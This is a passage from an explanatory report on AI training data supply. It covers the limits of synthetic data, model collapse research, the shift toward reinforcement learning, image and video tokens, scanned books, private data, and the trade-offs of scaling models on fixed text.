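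There is also a limit to how much a model can learn from a single subject. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a method that extracts concepts from several mathematical documents and recombines them into new text. The gains faded at around 300 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the effective stock. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, and one with 3 billion parameters reached its best at 4 trillion.

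No program can check essays or answers about history, so another model has to evaluate them. Epoch AI warned that if that model makes mistakes, using more computation to generate and select text may stop improving the text. Synthetic text is therefore a better substitute for web pages about programming and mathematics than for the rest of the web.

### Model collapse

Models trained on other models' output can also degrade badly. In a paper published in Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small models, each on text from the one before. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article about AI companies buying used books, reports that when they started from a Wikipedia passage about fourteenth-century church towers, the first model still wrote about architecture. The fifth wrote about translation, and the ninth described species of rabbit that don't exist.

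Model collapse, the loss of information when models train on other models' output, begins with rare material, because any finite sample leaves some of it out. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a million, and a model writes a million pages for its successor. Even if the model reproduces the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the fact appears on none of them. The successor can't learn it, and neither can any model trained on its output. Models also represent their training data imperfectly, and each one passes its errors on to the next.

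Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't throw away their human text whenever they train a new model. If they keep it and add synthetic text, the errors stay limited. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and sampling adds an error with variance *v* in each round. If new data replaces the old every time, the errors add up, and after *k* rounds the variance is *kv*. If developers keep everything, the new data in round *k* is only one part in *k* of the total, so it adds just *v*/*k*² to the variance. However many rounds follow, the sum is never more than

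$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^{2}}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

Later papers mostly agree that keeping human text matters, but they disagree on how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data replaces all the real data, and finds that keeping even 1% of the real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

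*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a less reassuring result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also notes the objection that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. A plateau is less severe than a model producing nonsense, but it is the more relevant danger for a developer who adds synthetic text in order to keep improving a model.

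Average scores can also hide declines in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that after a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained further on accumulated synthetic data, its strong skills tended to improve while its weak ones got worse.

None of this makes a runaway collapse likely, because developers still have their old crawls and mix human text with synthetic text. Rewriting existing pages is also safer than generating text from scratch, since each rewrite starts from a human page. The risk of losing rare knowledge is a reason to keep unusual human pages in the training data, but a much weaker reason to collect additional ordinary pages.

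### Learning from tasks

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers use automatically checked rewards for work such as mathematics and code, where an answer can be right or wrong. This training needs little human text because the model learns mainly from its own attempts.

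It is hard to tell how much computation has moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. The article, from a marketing firm, claims that the same is now true at the leading labs, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

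*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the labs were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning while continuing to refine pretraining. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Neither source gives the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning at any one lab.

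Reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining altogether, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to reinforce. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a computing budget between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For larger models, more reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it, so extra pretraining could be the better use of computation. These models were all tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

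The shift still weakens the forecast, because half of it derives the demand for text from total computation. If only a fraction *p* of the computation *C* goes into pretraining, the compute-optimal amount of text is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,p\,C}{6}}$$

The demand for text grows more slowly if pretraining's share of computation, *p*, keeps falling; a constant *p* reduces the demand but not its growth rate. If total computation grows fivefold each year while *p* halves, pretraining computation grows 2.5 times a year and the demand for text only 1.6 times. The disclosed training sets since Llama 3 have grown at close to that rate. This could be a coincidence, particularly as many of those sets come from developers with less computation than the leading labs, but it shows that a large shift to reinforcement learning could explain the slowdown without any shortage of text.

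### Images, video and scanned books

Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The most compact encoders it found turn an image into 32 tokens. Epoch AI counted these as 22 text tokens, after allowing for the larger vocabulary of text, and used the same figure for a second of video. The total is

$$(10\text{T} + 10\text{T}) \times 22 = 440\text{T tokens}$$

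which Epoch AI rounded to 400T. That is nearly as much as all the raw text on the indexed web.

The total depends heavily on the encoder. Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images and video would come to about 20,000T tokens. The amount of video is at least as uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 1,350T tokens, but their inputs give about 4,300T. Those inputs are a trillion seconds of video uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, 30 tokens per second, and a 7% YouTube share of internet traffic.

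A more basic uncertainty is whether pictures can teach a model what it would otherwise learn from text. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that most of the useful information in videos may be in the speech, and transcripts of YouTube's useful speech would total only about 7 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, however, continued training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on both together improved the model's language as well as its vision. This supports using images to supplement text, but it doesn't show that a trillion image tokens can replace a trillion text tokens.

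Scanned books are a much smaller source. TMTPost, citing 404 Media, reports that AI companies buy used books through a broker in orders of 1,000 to 1 million, with no preference for subject or author. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. The broker advertises books printed before 2022 as free of AI text. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year. At 120,000 tokens each, a million books hold only 0.12T tokens, so companies must be buying them for their quality.

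Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They considered this uneconomical for general pretraining, though small amounts of specialist writing could be worth the price.

### Conversations and private records

Far more text is private. In 2020, Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day, which Villalobos and colleagues converted to 165T tokens a year. They seem to have mistakenly multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing, which would give about 260T. But training on people's messages would be a grave violation of privacy, as they point out, and the messages belong to several competing companies.

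Conversations with chatbots are easier for AI companies to get, because users send them directly. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt is 50 tokens long, that is about 46 trillion tokens a year. Many prompts must be near-repeats or text pasted from elsewhere, so they contain less new human writing than that. The conversations may be most useful for showing what people want and where a model's answers fail.

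OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes controlled access to private data, argues that AI can't have run out of data because most data was never public. It estimates that developers have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that people, companies and governments hold the rest, more than 180 zettabytes. Hospital records and laboratory results, for example, contain knowledge that isn't on any web page.

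But the percentage is a poor guide to how much text is left. At 4 bytes per token, all the text on the indexed web would fill about 2 petabytes, roughly a hundred-millionth of 180 zettabytes. Most of the world's data must therefore be something other than prose, such as video, sensor readings and backup copies. OpenMined makes a stronger argument that the most useful data for a hospital or a company is its own. Developers can often use such data without pretraining on it, by giving a model the relevant records when it answers a question.

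A model that can search the web doesn't need to memorise public pages. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that developers have less reason to collect data that their models can look up. A model can't learn to read or reason through search, but search is a good substitute for pretraining on obscure or recent facts.

### Larger models on the same text

A developer with no more text can still build a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how far this would go with the loss equation of Hoffmann and colleagues:

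$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

They held the training text *D* at 300T tokens and let the number of parameters *N* grow. The last term then stays fixed while the middle one shrinks towards zero. At 15 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size for 300T tokens, the two terms are almost equal. With constants from a 2024 replication of the Chinchilla study (*A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366), the middle term is 0.0126 and the last is 0.0106.

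Even an infinitely large model would therefore remove only a little over half of the loss that more training could remove. Under normal scaling, a developer could achieve the same reduction with about nine times the parameters and nine times the text, which takes roughly 83 times the computation, hence the estimate of about two powers of ten.

| Increase in model size and computation | Remaining avoidable loss | Equivalent increase under normal scaling |
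|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0232 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.0162 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 0.0131 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.0117 | 46 times |
| Unlimited | 0.0106 | 83 times |

The first tenfold increase is nearly as good as normal scaling. Returns then fall quickly, because most of the remaining loss comes from the shortage of text.

This is probably optimistic for very large models, since Xu and colleagues found evidence that a shortage of text hurts them most. Larger models would also cost more to run, and a hundredfold increase would require 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over ten times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Larger models could sustain progress for a while after text runs short, but hardware limits how far developers could scale them up before the end of the decade.

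### Whether the remaining pages are worth the effort

Developers could leave much of the web unused because they get more from these substitutes. Consistent with this, Microsoft AI left out nearly half of its web text while training on its code more than twice, and companies buy used books for their text while free web pages go unused. Marion and colleagues also found that adding poorer pages improved a model no more than another pass over the best ones.

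Cheap computation could instead make poor pages worth including. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did better on unfiltered text, and rewriting the text might make that happen sooner. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the source pages made little difference once they mixed the rewrites with good original text. However, their poor pages had already passed FineWeb's basic filters, so the result may not apply to spam and broken menus.

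Rewriting the whole indexed web with a billion-parameter model would take about a tenth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4. Such a model uses about 2 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, so reading all 510T tokens and writing as many again would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who trained only on the rewrites would use every page's content without training on any page in its original form.

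Training on a rewritten page takes more computation than rewriting it, and as much as training on any other text of the same length. Developers could instead use that computation for code, another pass over a good page, or reinforcement learning. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered web text would be a better choice than filtered text only with 20 times the computation expected for full use in 2028. Below that level, developers have more reason to leave out the poorest pages than to include them.

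Rewriting, practice and extra parameters can't give a model facts that appear only on pages missing from its training data, although search can supply some of these facts.
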